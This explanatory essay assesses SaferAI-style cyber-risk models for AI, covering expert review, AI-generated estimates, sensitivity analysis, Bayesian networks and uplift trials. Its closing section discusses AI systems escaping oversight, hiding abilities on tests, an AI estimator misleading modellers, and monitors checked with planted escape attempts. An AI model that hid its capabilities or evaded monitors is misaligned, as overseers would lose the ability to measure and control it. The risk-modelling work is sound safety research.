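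The reviewer objected to all three altered estimates, each time in the right direction. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. That is a lot to conclude from one reviewer and three estimates, especially as SaferAI had warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The published results also cover only the altered steps, so we can't tell how many of the nine genuine estimates the reviewer disputed. That number matters because someone who objected to three of the twelve estimates at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of finding all the altered ones, while someone who objected to eight would have about a 1 in 4 chance.

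The alterations were also large. The reviewer's own guess for the first step was 60 percent, 1.2 times SaferAI's, so such a reviewer would have little reason to object to an error of that size. But errors of about that size at several steps can together double the total.

Reviewing single steps can still reveal alterations that partly cancel out in the total. Two of the alterations raised the attacker's chances and one lowered them. Together they would have cut the chance of passing all three steps from 32 to 19 percent. The ranges are so wide that someone who saw only the final loss would probably have noticed nothing.

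### AI systems as estimators

For the eight scenarios without human estimates, SaferAI gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked for an estimate from each. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

The only direct comparison between the AI system and people is for the ransomware scenario, which the nine experts had estimated. The AI system's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70 percent lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In practice, the experts' estimated increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI system's. Agreement on the probabilities is therefore poor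 evidence that the two methods agree on the risk.

SaferAI also checked whether the AI system's answers made sense on their own. In earlier tests, the system could roughly judge how hard a hacking puzzle was, and it gave attackers better chances when they were more skilled and worse chances against better defended targets. But in the ransomware model, it sometimes estimated a lower risk when the hypothetical AI system could solve a harder problem, which contradicts the assumption that such a system can also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' total rose steadily as the problems got harder, perhaps because they saw all the problems together and knew that their estimates were supposed to rise.

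A further problem probably explains part of the fall in risk in the two odd scenarios. For quantities, the model calculates an average from the lowest value, the most likely value and the highest value:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.2 million to $20 million, with an average of $4 million. The AI system then judges that AI makes attacks worse and raises the most likely value to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.6 million to $3 million. The average falls to $1.4 million, so in the model's results AI appears to cut the damage by almost two-thirds. SaferAI found this pattern of narrow, symmetrical ranges by reading the AI system's answers, after the surprising totals had shown where to look. The AI system had also argued that current AI tools would slow down elite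 attackers, which could be true, so some of the fall may be real.

None of these checks can show that the estimates are accurate. An AI system learns from what people have written, so it will probably repeat mistakes that most experts make. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because it uses AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. More capable systems might recognize what the questions are for and distort their answers. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept an estimate from an AI system than an equally accurate one from a person.

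### What sensitivity analysis can find

In a model that multiplies its factors, a 10 percent change in any factor changes the total by 10 percent, so the factors with the proportionally widest ranges add the most uncertainty to the total. In the small model, a range of 20 to 200 attackers would give a loss of $16 million to $160 million. A range of 0.3 to 0.5 for the chance of success at the first step would give a loss of only $30 million to $50 million. The modeller should therefore spend the next month improving the estimate of the number of attackers.

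SaferAI's own analysis was less helpful for choosing what to study, because the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Estimating any one of them precisely would leave most of the uncertainty.

SaferAI also used a method based on Shapley values to divide the increase in risk among the factors that jointly produced it. When a model multiplies its factors together, each factor's share is the logarithm of the multiple by which it grew, divided by the logarithm of the multiple by which the total grew. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed, losses triple. The additional attackers account for ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 63 percent of the increase, and the higher success rate accounts for the other 37 percent. No factor contributed the most in all nine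 models, and the number of attempts per attacker did not contribute the most in any of them.

If these shares stay about the same when different people make the estimates, a company has some reason to use them to choose defences. But sensitivity analysis varies only the numbers already in the models, so it can't test SaferAI's assumptions that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, that defenders don't respond, and that the models include every route to success.

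### Would one direct question work as well?

SaferAI's researchers have faced the objection that this detail may add little. Someone could instead show cybersecurity experts a new AI system, describe what it can do, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts could allow for effects that a multiplication leaves out. For example, if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence.

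These effects can be larger than the ones in the model. In the small example, AI raised the yearly loss to $88 million. If the better odds of success attract 25 more attackers, the loss becomes $132 million. If companies instead improve their backups and halve the chance of success at the last step, the loss falls to $44 million, close to its level before AI.

SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. When asked a broad question, they may picture different attacks and so appear to disagree about the risk. Older research on elicitation also found that breaking a quantity into parts improves the answers. A single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it can't help a company choose a defence.

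The last point is a convincing reason to use the model to rank safeguards, but it isn't evidence that the model's total is accurate. Murray and colleagues themselves accept that an expert who answers a broad question may account for routes that a detailed model omits, without saying so. The critics also have a good answer on disagreement. If experts agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model with a fixed structure hides that disagreement.

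SaferAI hopes to try both approaches and use each to check the other, but it hasn't had the time or money yet. In a fair test, researchers would ask one group of experts to estimate next year's ransomware losses directly and another to estimate the factors, then compare both totals with the losses that companies report.

### A Bayesian network with more of the connections

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. An arrow from "skill" to "gets in" means that the chance of getting in depends on the attacker's skill. SaferAI uses a simple network, in which each step depends mainly on the previous step and on the AI system's test score. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson and five colleagues, proposes building networks around whether a threat has crossed a risk threshold, the question a regulator would ask. These networks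 would include defences as well as attackers, and would model each attack in less detail than SaferAI's.

The extra arrows can change the answer a lot. Suppose half the attackers in the small model are skilled, with success chances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 at the three steps, and the rest have chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, but skilled attackers complete the attack 29.4 percent of the time and the others 1.8 percent. The overall success rate is therefore 15.6 percent instead of 10, which raises the yearly loss from $40 million to $62 million.

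SaferAI tries to address this by telling experts to assume that the attacker has succeeded at the previous step. Three-quarters of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled, so the right estimate for the second step is 0.6 instead of 0.5. For the third it is 0.65, and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.65 gives the correct 15.6 percent. Experts have to make this adjustment by intuition, while a network with an arrow from skill to every step makes it automatically. Such a network can also be used to infer skill from success. If investigators find that an attacker has passed the first two steps, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 50 to 88 percent. SaferAI's simpler network doesn't allow most inferences of this kind.

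Adding arrows to a Bayesian network increases the number of probabilities that someone has to estimate. A yes-or-no event that depends on three other yes-or-no events requires 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten requires 1,024. Experts already struggled with 50 estimates. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other, which is the effect the critics of SaferAI's model care most about. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* leaves open whether one large network or several smaller ones would work best, but expects near-term research to focus on small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. Starting small seems sensible, because a validator can ask about every number in a network that has only 20.

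### What the 2026 workshop proposed

The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not choose between these approaches. They expected to need several models side by side, partly because a model that works well for comparing defences may work badly for judging whether a risk has crossed a limit. When two models with different structures give conflicting results, the modellers can look for the assumption that causes the conflict.

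Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Modellers of AI catastrophe have no such record, so they will have to weight models by judgment. They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the same nine experts supplied the numbers for a SaferAI model and a larger Bayesian network, the two would share most of their errors, much like climate models that share code.

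The workshop's proposed register of assumptions would already be useful for the SaferAI models. It might contain entries like these:

| Assumption in the models | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|
| The best AI system solves about half of Cybench | A new system solves far more |
| Criminals can get around an AI system's safeguards | Evidence that safeguards stop most of them |
| Defences stay as they are | Companies widely use AI to find and repair their own flaws |
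| Ransomware gangs steal data and also encrypt it | Gangs switch to theft alone |

At least two of these reviews are due. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network without help, is almost certainly well past the first mark. Murray and colleagues report that Cl0p, a well-known gang, increasingly steals data without encrypting it. Anyone who still uses the late-2025 setting as "current AI" is probably underestimating what attackers can do.

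Participants also suggested partial validation, which means testing one component of a model when nobody can test the whole. An uplift study, a trial that measures how much AI helps people with a task, can provide such a test. SaferAI wants to publish predictions before uplift studies in cybersecurity, so that it can't adjust them afterwards.

One ransomware model implies that each gang will carry out many more attacks once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think security companies should be able to see this increase in ordinary crime data. If they don't, the model needs revising. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI systems, defences and criminal habits are all changing at once.

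### A trial with 153 novices

Biology offers an example of partial validation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices in a real laboratory were randomly assigned to work with or without help from mid-2025 AI systems. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

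How much this result counts against a risk model depends on what the model predicted. Suppose, using invented rates, that half the novices had AI and 20 percent of the others completed the tasks. If a model assumed that AI would triple the completion rate to 60 percent, a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected the difference, so the modeller would have to give up the assumption. If AI doubled the rate, the trial would detect the difference about 80 percent of the time. But if AI multiplied the rate by 1.3, to 26 percent, the trial would find a significant difference only about 14 percent of the time. Detecting an effect that small 80 percent of the time would take about 1,500 people.

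In the small model, a factor of 1.3 at each of three steps more than doubles the total risk. A null result in one trial can therefore rule out a large effect without ruling out an important increase in total risk.

The trial also tested only particular AI systems. In SaferAI's method, every factor varies with the AI system's capability, and a trial measures one point on that curve. The rest of the curve could be flat, or it could rise steeply once AI systems can guide a novice past the task where most people get stuck. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network rose steeply between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. A biology trial with late-2026 systems could find the same null result, but we can't infer that from the first trial. People may also get better at using AI, which would change the result even for the same system.

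A modeller can still use the trial by entering the measured effect, with its full uncertainty, for mid-2025 systems and keeping a separate, wider range for later ones. Repeating the trial every year would show whether the effect has started to rise. The result shouldn't go into a cyberattack model, because it comes from novices handling cells and laboratory equipment, which hackers don't have to do.

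### Carrying the method over to loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe the method could also apply to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight and pursues its own ends, but they note that there is no baseline. Criminals attacked companies long before AI could help them, so a modeller can start with $40 million a year and estimate how much AI adds. Without advanced AI, the number of AI systems that escape control each year is zero, and multiplying it by 2.2 changes nothing. The modeller has to estimate the absolute frequency directly.

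The other inputs are also weaker for loss of control. Cybersecurity has an agreed catalogue of attackers' tactics, but Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control has no equivalent, so two teams may divide the same scenario into steps that can't be compared. Police can at least try to count criminals, but someone modelling loss of control would need to know how often an AI system would try to escape, which may depend on its training in ways that nobody understands. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to this risk.

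Test scores also become less reliable, because an AI system that wanted to escape might hide its abilities. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of an escape at 1 in 10,000 if the scores are accurate and 1 in 100 if the system hid its abilities. If there is a 5 percent chance that it hid them, the overall chance of an escape is about 6 in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the case where it did. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh every other number in such a model. Asking an AI system to supply the missing estimates would make the problem worse, since that system might have the same reasons to mislead.

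Partial validation still works for some steps. A developer can plant realistic escape attempts, like the faulty updates in the power company example, and count how many the monitors miss. A modeller who assumed fewer misses has to correct that step, even though nobody knows how often real attempts would occur.
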